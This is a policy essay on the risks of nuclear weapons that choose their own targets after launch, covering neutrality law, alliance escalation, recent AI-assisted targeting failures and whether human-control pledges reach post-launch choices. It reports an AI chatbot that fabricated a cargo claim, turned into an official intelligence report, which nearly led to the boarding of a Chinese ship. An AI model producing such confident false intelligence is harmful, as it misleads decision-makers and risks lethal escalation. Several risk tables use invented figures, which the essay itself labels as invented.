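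Fallout has harmed people from a third country. In March 1954, an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll was more than twice as powerful as its designers had predicted. It dropped radioactive ash on the Lucky Dragon, a Japanese fishing boat outside the declared danger zone. All 23 crew members fell ill, and one died that September. The United States paid Japan $2 million without accepting legal liability.

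With a fixed target, planners can check the weather forecast and the distance to the nearest border before they recommend a strike. If the weapon were choosing among ships across thousands of square miles, they would have to check both for every place it might explode, throughout its search. They could set the search area well away from land, but that safeguard would depend on the weapon staying inside the area.

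### Interference by an outsider

Cold War strategists feared that a small or new nuclear power might deliberately provoke a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. In *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, Johnson (2021) points out that no such catalytic nuclear war ever happened, but argues that AI and cyberattacks are making the danger more plausible. Even outsiders without nuclear weapons, in Johnson's view, could manipulate warning systems or the information leaders see.

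In the main example in Johnson's article, which involved no hacking, a website falsely reported in 2016 that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack. Pakistan's defence minister responded on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. Israel's defence ministry said the report was fictitious, and the dispute went no further. The episode shows that a false story can provoke a minister into making a threat, though a threat falls far short of a launch.

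To redirect a weapon with fixed coordinates, an outsider would have to change the coordinates or interfere with the weapon's navigation. Cutting the weapon's radio link would not rule this out because, as Horowitz and colleagues note, someone could plant malicious code in its maintenance software. An outsider could also try to lure a ship-hunting torpedo to another country's port by playing recorded warship noise nearby.

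This would be hard to arrange, because the outsider would have to know roughly where the torpedo was, what sounds it was set to detect and when somebody had launched it. The trick would also work only if a nuclear strike were already under way, so it is better suited to widening a nuclear war than to starting one.

### What the law says about neutral countries

The 1907 Hague Convention on neutrality in land war begins with the rule that "the territory of neutral Powers is inviolable". Warring states must also refrain from hostile acts in neutral waters. A neutral merchant ship on the high seas has weaker protection, since it can become a lawful target by, for example, carrying troops for one side. A seeker that sorts ships by size or sound cannot detect whether a ship has lost its protection.

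In its 1996 advisory opinion on the legality of nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice described neutrality as a fundamental principle. Subject to the United Nations Charter, it applies to all international armed conflicts, "whatever type of weapons might be used". A nuclear weapon that exploded on neutral soil would therefore fall under the same rule as a conventional bomb.

The opinion is less clear about fallout. Nauru, a Pacific island state, argued that neutrality protects a country from damage that crosses its border as well as from invading troops. The United States argued that neutrality had never guaranteed immunity from every effect of a war fought elsewhere. The Court mentioned Nauru's argument but did not rule on how much cross-border damage would break the law.

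The judges split seven to seven, and the president's casting vote decided that using nuclear weapons would generally be unlawful. The Court could not reach a definite conclusion about extreme self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. It did not say that a state in that position could disregard its neighbours' neutrality. Advisory opinions are not binding, though they carry considerable weight.

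A state that breaks international law owes full reparation for the injury, according to articles that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001. Reparation can mean restoring what the state damaged, paying compensation or formally apologising. The state owes it even if it did not intend the harm, unless the rule it broke requires intent. The United States followed much the same principle after its bombers mistakenly attacked the Swiss town of Schaffhausen in 1944 and killed 40 people. By 1949 it had paid Switzerland tens of millions of francs for this and other wartime damage.

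The attacker might plead force majeure, meaning that an irresistible force or unforeseen event made it impossible to obey the law. A freak fault in the guidance system might qualify. The defence fails if the state helped to cause the situation or accepted the risk of it. A government that sent a self-targeting weapon into a shipping lane would struggle to deny accepting the risk of hitting merchant ships. No court has decided such a case. A legal claim would take years, and the injured country would have to decide on its military response much sooner.

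### Why an alliance might join the war

A country hit by mistake may have allies that have promised to defend it. Article 5 of NATO's founding treaty says that an armed attack on one member in Europe or North America counts as an attack on all. Suppose Russia fired a nuclear weapon at a Ukrainian ship in the Black Sea, and the weapon's seeker led it into a port in Romania, a NATO member. The war could then draw in all 32 NATO countries, three of which have nuclear weapons. Other alliances could have a similar effect. Russia and North Korea, for example, promised each other military assistance in a 2024 treaty.

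Before deciding how to respond, NATO's members would have to agree that an armed attack had taken place, and the treaty does not say whether an accident counts. In the Oil Platforms case, the International Court of Justice gave weight to whether an attacker had aimed specifically at the United States. By that reasoning, a hit by a weapon that chose its own target might not count as an armed attack. However, many lawyers have criticised the judgment, and a government whose port had been destroyed might largely disregard it.

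If the members did agree, each would need to take only "such action as it deems necessary", which could include armed force but would not have to. NATO has invoked Article 5 once, after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

Article 6 also limits the promise to attacks on members' territory in Europe and North America, and on their forces, ships and aircraft in the Mediterranean and the North Atlantic. Mistakenly sinking a French frigate in the Indian Ocean would not trigger Article 5, but sinking one off Brittany could.

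The missiles that fell in Poland in November 2026 show that an incident on a NATO member's territory can remain far from collective war. NATO called them a "grave violation" of Polish airspace (PBS News, *NATO calls Russian missiles landing in Poland a 'grave violation' of airspace*, 2026). Two days later, Poland had still not invoked even Article 4, which only provides for consultations (Kommersant, *Польша не задействовала статью 4 Устава НАТО после прилета ракет и дрона*, 2026). The secretary general's staff had reportedly urged members to use Article 4 sparingly so that it would not lose its meaning (Kommersant, *Rapporteur*, 2026).

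In early December, NATO allies were still divided over Poland's request to consider destroying Russian missiles before they landed, according to ABC News' *Poland urges NATO to destroy Russian missiles, drones before they land* (2026). Secretary General Mark Rutte said there was "no consensus" on shooting them down over Ukraine. NATO acts by unanimity, so one member can block a collective response.

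A NATO member cannot prevent another member from acting alone. The United Nations Charter allows any state to help a country that has suffered an armed attack, if that country asks. After a nuclear explosion in a Romanian port, the United States, Britain or France could respond at Romania's request while the other allies were still debating whether the port was the intended target.

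## Is the risk greater than when people choose the target?

The risk is probably greater against fixed targets and in crowded seas, but less clearly so against a warship in open ocean. People also choose wrong targets, even with accurate weapons and plenty of time to check, so a nuclear weapon that selects its own target adds danger only if it chooses worse than people would have, given the same order.

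### Three factors

The danger that Horowitz and colleagues described in 2019 requires a launch, then a wrong hit, then escalation. Its probability is the product of three others:

risk = P(launch) × P(wrong hit, if launched) × P(escalation, if the hit is wrong)

The numbers below are invented and apply to one severe crisis. Escalation here means that the war grows beyond the strike the leaders ordered.

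| Case | Launch | Wrong hit | Escalation | Risk per 10,000 crises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People choose the target | 1% | 2% | 50% | 1 |
| Seeker chooses in crowded water | 1% | 18% | 50% | 9 |
| Seeker rejects wrong objects well | 1% | 1% | 50% | 0.5 |
| Same good seeker, but leaders are readier to fire | 3% | 1% | 50% | 1.5 |
| Poor seeker, and leaders avoid using it | 0.2% | 10% | 50% | 1 |
| Victim believes in an accident and waits | 1% | 4% | 20% | 0.8 |

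A good seeker halves the risk in the third row, but the benefit disappears in the fourth row because leaders trust the weapon enough to use it more often. Victims tend to infer intent from the damage, so the last row probably understates the risk.

The formula leaves out strikes that hit the right target, which can also widen a war. If they do so 40% of the time, the total risk of a wider war is about 40 in 10,000 when people choose the target and about 42 in 10,000 with the seeker in crowded water. With the good seeker and leaders who are readier to launch, it is about 120 in 10,000. On these numbers, making wrong hits nine times as likely raises the risk much less than making a launch three times as likely, although the calculation doesn't count the extra harm of drawing in a third country.

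Letting a weapon choose its own target could make a launch more or less likely. Commanders might refuse to rely on a seeker they couldn't test. But a weapon that could find a carrier or a truck-mounted missile would give leaders a nuclear option they would otherwise lack. The other side might also fire early for fear of losing its forces. Kristensen and colleagues note that nuclear-armed states can see weapons suited to a first strike as destabilising if those weapons could seriously weaken their ability to retaliate.

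### Wrong places and unwilling enemies

On May 7, 1999, during NATO's air campaign over Kosovo, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The bombs hit the building the crew had aimed at. The CIA had proposed it as a target, believing it was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, which was a few hundred metres away.

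CIA officers had the correct street address for the intended target, but they estimated its position on a map from the numbering of nearby streets. The Chinese embassy had moved in 1996, and the databases that reviewers used to protect diplomatic buildings still showed its old location. One intelligence officer doubted that the building was the right one and raised this with colleagues, but the strike went ahead. The United States apologised and later paid $28 million to China for the building and $4.5 million to the victims and their families. China rejected the explanation that the bombing was a mistake.

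Several checks offer little more protection than one when they all rely on the same record. If three reviewers each miss 10% of wrong targets for unrelated reasons, only one wrong target in 1,000 gets past all of them. If they all consult the same outdated database, as many as 100 in 1,000 could.

People can also put a third country on the target list deliberately. SIOP-62, the American nuclear war plan that took effect in 1961, provided for an attack with more than 3,000 weapons on the Soviet Union, China and Eastern Europe. It would have struck China even if China had not joined the war. General David Shoup, who commanded the Marine Corps, objected to killing millions of Chinese people in a war that wasn't theirs. The next version, in 1962, let the president leave China out.

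SIOP-62 would have deliberately done more harm to a third country than any stray missile could have. But the plan was written down before any war, so a general could read it and object, and officials could change it.

### The school at Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. The strike killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026). These were land-attack missiles, which flew to coordinates that people had entered rather than choosing the target themselves.

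The evidence for outdated data is strong. The New York Times (2026) reported that officers at US Central Command had set the coordinates using old information from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The building had once belonged to the naval base next door, but by 2017 the school was walled off from the base and had its own entrances and website. Torpey, citing a Bloomberg investigation, reports that an analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't linked to the main targeting database.

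AI was involved, but accounts differ on how much it mattered. Central Command used the Maven Smart System, targeting software from Palantir. Klare (2026) says in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons for them. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Minab site was entered into Maven as a military facility and came out as a recommended target for the first day. Some users expected Maven to flag outdated records, though it is unclear why. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

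An earlier article, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), cites former military officials and others who blamed the people who had built the target list over many years. Albergotti argues that AI might have prevented the strike by comparing old and new satellite pictures or finding the school online. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) gives a different account, in which three CNN sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained warnings to recheck old intelligence and that officials ignored them for "expediency".

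So some people may have trusted the software to make a check it didn't make, while others skipped a check it had prompted them to make. Both could be true, since they may involve different users or different parts of the system. No published account establishes whether the school would still have been hit without Maven. The false record was years older than the war, and planners working by hand could have copied it too.

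Maven probably made the mistake harder to catch in time, because it let planners prepare so many strikes so quickly. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Central Command team responsible for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no such team reviewed the Minab site before the missiles were launched. Former officials told O'Connor (*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026) that AI systems had largely worked as programmed, but that the people using them may have been unable to keep up.

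The Pentagon has not released its review, and the US government has not publicly accepted responsibility. An official quoted in a CNN report carried by KEYT said the failures went back years and involved several layers. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target.

Nuclear planners also face the problem of old records, because their targets may stay in a database for years. They usually have more time to check these targets, but a long peacetime review did not prevent the strike on the school.

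### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, a false report circulated across the US military, warning that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The report nearly led American forces to board the ship. CNN revealed the incident that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo, according to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026). The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, and the familiar format apparently made the answer look more reliable than it was. Military aircraft were already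 in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the evidence and stopped the operation.

AI's part in the error is clearer here than at Minab, because the chatbot produced the false claim. But the story relies on four anonymous sources. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying and, as The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes, did not say where the ship was going. It is also unclear exactly how officials discovered the error. One source said the report had "almost started a war", but that is an untestable judgement about what China would have done after a boarding.

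*Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) quotes Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs war games at Stanford. She said that bad intelligence officers had always failed to question their data, and that AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see where the data came from. Hruby and Miller call excessive trust in a machine's results automation bias. Keating also cites reports that Israeli personnel in Gaza often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI targeting system that reportedly made errors as much as 10% of the time.

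A nuclear strike could begin with the same kind of mistake, because AI can influence the choice of target even when people make it. If an AI-assisted report wrongly identified a ship as a missile carrier and a president ordered an attack on it, even a perfectly accurate weapon would destroy the wrong ship.

### What a choice after launch adds

In all three recent cases, people had a chance to catch the mistake before the attack, but they took it only with the Chinese ship. Nobody has that chance when a seeker accepts the wrong object minutes before impact.

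The value of a human check depends on how many errors people catch. Suppose planners choose the wrong target 4% of the time, and reviewers catch half of these errors. The final error rate is 2%, so a seeker would have to be wrong less than 2% of the time to do better. If the reviewers approve everything they receive, the error rate stays at 4%, and the seeker would only have to be wrong less often than that.

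A seeker also has less information about what it has found than people can have. Shabibi (2026) reports in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that during the 2019 American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed. The ground commander called in an attack on it, which killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said they were farm workers on their way home, a claim the US military rejected. The software had correctly detected a vehicle, but a camera could not show whether its passengers were a threat, and in this case the American personnel didn't know either.

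Weapons that share software can also all make the same mistake at once. If ten weapons each have an independent 2% chance of hitting the wrong object, there is an 18% chance that at least one will, but almost no chance that all ten will. If a shared flaw causes every error, there is only a 2% chance of any wrong hit, but if one weapon hits the wrong object, all ten will.

People can also rely on the same wrong information, as they did with the outdated databases behind the strikes in Belgrade and Minab, but they can sometimes correct it between attacks. After Minab, Palantir added functions that recheck the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already caught some anomalies. Engineers couldn't make such corrections to nuclear torpedoes already at sea without a working link to them.

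### When a seeker could do better

A seeker has a clear advantage over the people who launched it because it examines the target area later than they did. It could find that a warship has left, or that a ferry has taken its place. A weapon with fixed coordinates would explode there anyway. Software also doesn't get tired or frightened. Hruby and Miller note that rule-based systems work consistently in well-defined conditions and can often outperform human operators, but conditions in a battle at sea after a nuclear explosion are far from well defined.

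Later information would not have corrected every human error. In Belgrade, a seeker could have rejected the embassy only if it had carried a picture of the arms agency's real headquarters, and planners who had that picture might have noticed the mistake. At Minab, the school was in a former base building, so a seeker looking for that building would have found it, although comparing the site with an old photograph might have revealed the new walls and football pitch.

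There is also little evidence from conventional war that AI has made targeting safer. Shabibi argues that no evidence supports the claim that Maven reduced civilian harm or improved accuracy. Albergotti is more hopeful and compares military AI with self-driving cars, which still have terrible accidents but fewer fatal ones than human drivers. The comparison is weak for nuclear weapons, because cars drive the same kinds of road every day and investigators can count the crashes. Albergotti also warns that automation could produce deadly errors on a large scale.

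Precision is a better argument. Because blast radius grows with the cube root of yield, a weapon that lands twice as close to a bunker needs only an eighth of the yield. Planners could replace a 100-kiloton warhead with a 12.5-kiloton one. If both exploded on the ground, the formula in Glasstone and Dolan's handbook would put the edge of the heavily contaminated area about 28 miles downwind for the smaller warhead and 71 miles for the larger. Kristensen and colleagues point out that many military targets are in or near cities, so the smaller warhead could save a great many lives.

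However, a missile can achieve this precision by correcting its course towards coordinates that people have chosen (degree 2), without selecting a target itself. A smaller warhead may also seem easier to use, which could raise the chance of launch.

### Fixed targets, moving warships and crowded seas

The case against letting a weapon choose its target is much stronger when the target is fixed. A harbour or missile silo will still be there when the weapon arrives, so letting the weapon choose another object adds a new way to fail. Better maps, fresh satellite pictures and independent reviewers would do more to prevent mistakes like those in Belgrade and Minab. If designers want a last check, they can let the weapon's seeker cancel the attack but not choose another target.

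The same design could also work against moving ships. Suppose planners send a weapon to where they expect a warship to be. When the weapon arrives, the warship is there 60% of the time, another ship is there 10% of the time, and the sea is empty 30% of the time. The seeker recognises the warship 95% of the time and mistakes another ship for it 2% of the time. The last row of the table repeats the earlier result for a weapon that searches for its target among 20 other ships.

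| What the weapon may do | Hits the warship | Hits another ship | Hits neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explode at the expected place | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Check that place, then attack or cancel | 57% | 0.2% | 42.8% |
| Search the area and choose a target | 78.2% | 18.5% | 3.3% |

Letting the seeker cancel an attack removes nearly all the wrong hits and reduces right ones by only three percentage points. These invented figures suggest that most of the danger comes from letting the seeker keep searching. A commander might still prefer the searching weapon, because it sinks the warship most often.

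An enemy could cause the weapon to cancel its attack by disguising a ship so that the seeker rejected it. After cancelling, the warhead would still have to disarm itself reliably and come down somewhere, which is easier to arrange in deep ocean than over another country.

The case for letting a weapon choose its own target is strongest against a warship in open ocean, after a short flight and with a recent sighting. Few other ships would be within range of the seeker, and one weapon might replace the 36 or more large warheads needed to cover the whole area. Such a barrage would also destroy any neutral ship there, so using a seeker instead would make a wrong hit less likely.

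But leaders might never order 36 warheads to sink one ship. If their realistic alternatives were a conventional missile or no attack, the seeker would make practical a nuclear strike that would not otherwise have happened. The total risk could then rise even if the chance of a wrong hit after launch were small. Where operators can watch the ship and have a working link to the weapon, they could update it in flight, so it would not need to choose its target.

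The argument for letting weapons choose their own targets is even weaker when those targets are truck-mounted nuclear missiles. The missiles can hide among ordinary trucks and decoys, and a state that feared losing them might launch them first.

Letting the weapon choose its target clearly adds risk in crowded seas. With 100 other ships nearby, the seeker in the earlier calculation hit one of them more often than its target. People also make mistakes in such waters, as the report on the Chinese ship shows. But they can wait for the warship to leave the shipping lane, send an aircraft to take a closer look, or call off the attack because too many countries have ships there.

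## Do promises of human control cover a choice made after launch?

Promises of human control mostly do not cover a choice the weapon makes after launch. The usual promise is that people will control the decision to use a nuclear weapon, and a president who orders a launch keeps that promise even if the weapon then picks what it hits. The American, British and French promises also cover the actions that carry out the decision, but none of the three governments appears to have said whether a choice by the weapon's software counts as one of those actions.

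States broadly agree that people should stay in control of nuclear decisions but have yet to define which actions this covers, as Su, Wan and colleagues found in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (2025). Suppose a president orders a nuclear strike on an enemy carrier group, a crew launches the missile, and its seeker chooses one ship out of several (degree 3 of the four). The table gives the most natural reading of each text for this case. The last two rows cover the UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) and a draft from the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, described in the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026).

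| Text | What people must control | Would the example break it? |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions | Arguably |
| US bill, 2023 (not passed) | Launch, and choosing targets for a launch | Probably |
| US statement of policy in law, 2024 | Human actions that carry out the president's decisions | Probably not |
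| British and French pledge, 2022 | Much the same as the US review | Arguably |
| US-China statement, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| Chinese white paper, 2025 | "Relevant weapons systems" | Unclear |
| Russian nuclear doctrine, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons, which belongs to the president | No |
| UN General Assembly resolution, 2025 | Command, control and communications systems | No |
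| Non-Proliferation Treaty draft, May 2026 (not adopted) | Nuclear weapons "at all times" | Yes, if read literally |

### American policy and law

In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human in the loop for every action critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. If the president has ordered an attack on a carrier, picking out the carrier from its escorts is surely critical to executing the order, and the missile does this with no human in the loop. A government lawyer could reply that the president's decision was to start using nuclear weapons, and that the crew had fully executed it once the missile left its tube.

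The promise to keep a human in the loop for ending nuclear use probably refers to an order to stop firing, not to a way of stopping a weapon in flight, because the United States cannot recall its ballistic missiles and has never suggested that they break the policy.

The second Trump administration published no nuclear posture review in 2025, and Saalman's February 2026 survey lists no successor to the 2022 review. In March 2025, General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, repeated the 2022 sentence to Congress almost word for word. The wording outlasted the administration that wrote it, although a general's testimony binds a president less than a published policy would.

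In 2023, members of both parties introduced a bill in Congress to bar federal funding for a nuclear launch by an autonomous weapons system without "meaningful human control", which it defined to include control over the selection of targets. The ban also covered using such a system to select or engage targets for the purposes of a launch. Congress did not pass the bill, but it comes closer than any other American text to addressing a weapon that chooses its target after launch. Its wording about targets still fits software that draws up a list before launch better than a seeker that searches afterwards.

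Congress enacted a weaker statement of policy in the defence act for fiscal year 2025, which provides that the use of AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decisions requires positive human actions. A crew takes a positive human action when it turns its launch keys, even if the missile later chooses its own target.

### Britain, France, China and Russia

Britain and France have promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their decisions on nuclear use. Their promise is as ambiguous as the American one. Neither country is known to have a nuclear weapon that looks for its own target, so neither has had to decide how the promise applies to such a weapon.

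In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on a narrower formula, which affirms the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons" but doesn't mention executing that decision. One could argue that deciding to use a weapon always means deciding to use it against something, so if nobody chose the ship, nobody decided to use the weapon on it. But either government could answer that its leader had decided to use the weapon against the fleet.

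A year later, in a white paper on arms control, China returned to older wording that does not single out nuclear weapons, saying that "all relevant weapons systems" should be under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions". This is vaguer than the 2024 statement but could cover more, because it applies to control of the weapon and not just the decision. China has not said which systems are relevant. When it used similar wording in 2021, it added that efforts must be made to ensure that people could suspend such weapons at any time. A ballistic missile in flight would fail that test, so China probably either excluded its nuclear missiles or did not mean the test literally.

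China has also told the United Nations that an autonomous weapon is unacceptable if it combines several features, including that nobody can stop it and that it keeps learning by itself. A missile that used fixed software to choose which ship to hit would not fit that description.

Russia has made no comparable pledge. Its published nuclear doctrine gives the president the decision to use nuclear weapons and contains nothing about how a weapon finds its target. This gap matters most in practice because Russia is the country most likely to have nuclear weapons with ship-seeking radar.

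India's definition of full autonomy in the UN talks could exclude a missile that chooses its target after launch. In May 2025 India called human judgement essential, but described full autonomy as the absence of a human across the "cumulative" steps of identifying, selecting and engaging a target. If a person chose the fleet and the missile chose the ship, India could say that a person had taken part. According to Saalman, Indian envoys have refused to discuss how AI relates to nuclear weapons at all.

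### The General Assembly vote

On December 1, 2025, the General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons. It also urged nuclear-armed states to declare that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". These systems warn of an attack and carry leaders' orders. A missile's seeker does neither of these things, and a torpedo without a radio has no contact with these systems once it leaves the submarine.

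The resolution comes closest to the problem in its introduction, where the Assembly worries about "accidental, unintended or unauthorized use". A strike on the wrong ship would be unintended, but the use of the weapon would have been intended and authorised.

The Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, as did Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. The committee vote a month earlier was 115 to 8, also with 44 abstentions, Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) write in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that every nuclear weapon state either abstained or voted against. If they are right, China must have abstained, since it was not among the nine.

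Britain, France and the United States thus opposed a resolution that cites their own promises with approval. Their votes do not withdraw those promises, but they suggest that the three governments prefer to interpret the promises themselves. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not legally binding in any case.

### The treaty draft that went furthest

On May 6, 2026, Do Hung Viet, the president of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference, circulated a first draft of its final document. It called for effective human control over nuclear weapons "at all times". That includes the minutes or hours between launch and detonation, so a weapon that chose its own target would break this rule. But such a strict reading would also prohibit ballistic missiles, because people don't control them in flight, and the drafters presumably didn't intend that.

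Many states supported the wording, but several wanted the document to mention decisions on nuclear use specifically. *NPT 2026 Draft Outcome Document*, an unofficial and unverified comparison of the drafts, indicates that the next version, a week later, called for human control over "decisions to employ nuclear weapons" instead. If the comparison is accurate, the change made the text clearer but removed the only phrase that covered choices made after launch.

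Russia then objected that the passage was unnecessary, and the final draft omitted it, according to Sethi and Samudra (2026), in *The NPT's Ownership Crisis*. They conclude that the nuclear-armed states want to keep human responsibility for nuclear use as a bargaining chip. That may be true of Russia, but the omission is weak evidence about the others, because Russia alone had opposed the language in earlier drafts, according to Rauf (2026), in *The Bomb Wins Again*. Russia's objection is also hard to interpret. Russia may think its doctrine already keeps a person in charge, or it may want to avoid questions about Perimeter and Poseidon.

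The passage would not have taken effect even if it had been kept. The conference ended on May 22 without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) quotes Viet as saying a sentence about Iran was "a very important reason" for the failure.

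Separate UN talks deal with autonomous weapons in general. In November 2026, countries at the talks committed to developing regulations by 2028, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). After opposition from the United States and Russia, the agreement left open whether future measures would be binding (CNA, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Because the talks take place under a convention on conventional weapons, even strict regulations might not cover a nuclear missile unless the drafters mentioned it.

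### Control for nuclear weapons, judgement for the rest

The United States promises "human control" over nuclear use but only "human judgment" over conventional force. The second phrase comes from the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, which requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Michael Horowitz, one of the three analysts who made the 2019 argument, later helped draft the directive as a Pentagon official. He says it deliberately avoids the word "loop", which wrongly suggests that somebody watches a weapon from launch to impact. In October 2023, a State Department advisory board urged the government to resist the phrase "human control" because it implies supervision until impact.

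If control means supervision until impact, the United States' promise of human control over nuclear weapons rules out any nuclear weapon that chooses its own target. But no one supervises an American ballistic missile until impact. So the government must mean something weaker by control over nuclear use, and it has not explained what.

The difference between the two standards causes problems for dual-capable weapons. Suppose a navy buys an anti-ship missile that can carry a conventional or a nuclear warhead. Its seeker chooses among ships, which the looser standard allows. In a crisis, the crew fits the nuclear warhead. The stricter standard now applies, but the seeker, the software and the crew's training haven't changed. Unless the designers included a separate nuclear mode, it is too late to meet the stricter standard.

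The United States has no such missile today, but old proposals to put nuclear warheads in Mark 48 torpedoes would have created a similar problem. China's DF-26 could create it too if a nuclear version ever kept the anti-ship seeker. An enemy could not tell which standard the crew had followed, because the missile looks the same from outside with either warhead.

### Whether the Pentagon directive reaches nuclear weapons

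The 2023 directive applies to guided munitions that can select targets. Its exceptions include mines, unguided munitions and cyber weapons but not nuclear weapons, so the directive appears to cover a nuclear missile with a seeker. It does not ban such a missile, but developers would have to test it in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. They would also have to design it to stop or ask an operator if it could not finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. Senior officials would have to approve it before development and again before it entered service, though the deputy secretary of defense could waive these reviews in cases of urgent military need.

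The directive does not require senior reviews for semi-autonomous weapons, and a missile that locks on after launch can count as semi-autonomous if only the intended targets are likely to be in view. A nuclear missile meant to attack isolated fleets might therefore avoid senior review, even though nobody could say beforehand which ship it would hit.

The Pentagon also has safety standards specifically for nuclear weapons, which require measures to prevent a weapon from being armed, launched or released by accident or without authority. In the example, everyone who armed and launched the missile had authority to do so.

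All of this describes the 2023 version of the directive. In June 2026, the president gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it. That period ended in early September, and a revised text could change any of these requirements.

### A ban on fully autonomous nuclear weapons

Hruby and Miller proposed in 2021 that states consider banning fully autonomous nuclear weapons until the technology is better understood and proven. The ban could still allow some semi-autonomous functions. But full autonomy is difficult to define. Their wider test lists five abilities, from changing course to returning home.

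If a weapon must meet all five criteria to count as fully autonomous, a missile that chooses which ship to hit would be legal, because it cannot return home. If meeting any one is enough, the ban would cover a warhead that dodges interceptors on its way to fixed coordinates, and Russia and China would certainly refuse to accept it. The shorter definition, which depends on "meaningful human control", is much better suited to a treaty, but a state could still argue that ordering the launch was meaningful control. A ban would work only if it required a person to select the target.

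### Weapons that nobody can recall

Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, two nuclear policy experts, suggested banning or limiting fully autonomous nuclear weapons that operators cannot recall or redirect in a crisis. This proposal makes the most sense for a slow weapon such as Poseidon, which could still be at sea when the two sides agreed to stop fighting. Hruby and Miller thought the proposal might deserve consideration later but preferred a complete ban for now.

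A recall order prevents a wrong hit only if operators find out about the mistake and can reach the weapon in time. Take the earlier calculation in which a seeker hit one of 20 other ships 18.5% of the time. If operators noticed half of these errors in time, and their order got through in 80% of those cases, they would prevent 40% of the wrong hits:

18.5% × (1 − 0.5 × 0.8) = 11.1%

Both inputs are invented and probably too optimistic. To notice an error, operators would need the images from the weapon's seeker, and a weapon that can transmit those can usually also transmit a request for permission to strike. Recall is nearly useless for a missile that reaches its target in five minutes. A state worried about its second-strike capability would also be reluctant to add a communications link that an enemy could attack.

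### Fail-safe reviews

In a fail-safe review, a government examines its own nuclear forces for ways an accident, a false warning or an intruder could lead to nuclear use. The US Congress ordered an independent review of this kind in 2021. Such reviews need no treaty, and the reviewers can see secret details of the weapons that no foreign inspector could.

A review that looks only for faults could miss a seeker that attacks the largest echo in its search area, because that seeker is working as designed. Reviewers would have to ask what else each weapon could hit if nothing went wrong. They should also ask who chose the search area, how old the sighting could be at impact, and what the weapon would do if it found nothing. A government that asked these questions might well decide on its own to take the seeker off a nuclear missile, though its rivals would have to trust that it had done so.

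### Proposals to make human control operational

Several recent proposals start from the complaint that "human control" is only a slogan. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for cooperative security agreements that turn the broad principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear-armed states identify which features of AI systems they find destabilising and work out how human oversight should apply to different nuclear functions. They would back this with safety standards and reliability testing.

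Safeguards that deal only with launch authority don't cover a choice the missile makes after launch. A state could have two people check every warning, keep AI out of the president's briefing and require three keys for a launch, and the missile would still choose which ship to hit. The approach of Su and colleagues is more promising because it treats each function separately, so states would only need to add "choosing the target after launch" to the list. They could start with that item, since most of them would give up no capability they are known to have.

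### A rule that a person fixes every aimpoint

A short rule could close the gap:

*No state will launch a nuclear weapon unless a person has fixed every point at which it may detonate. A person may change the point during flight. The weapon's software may steer towards the point or cancel the attack, but it may not choose another.*

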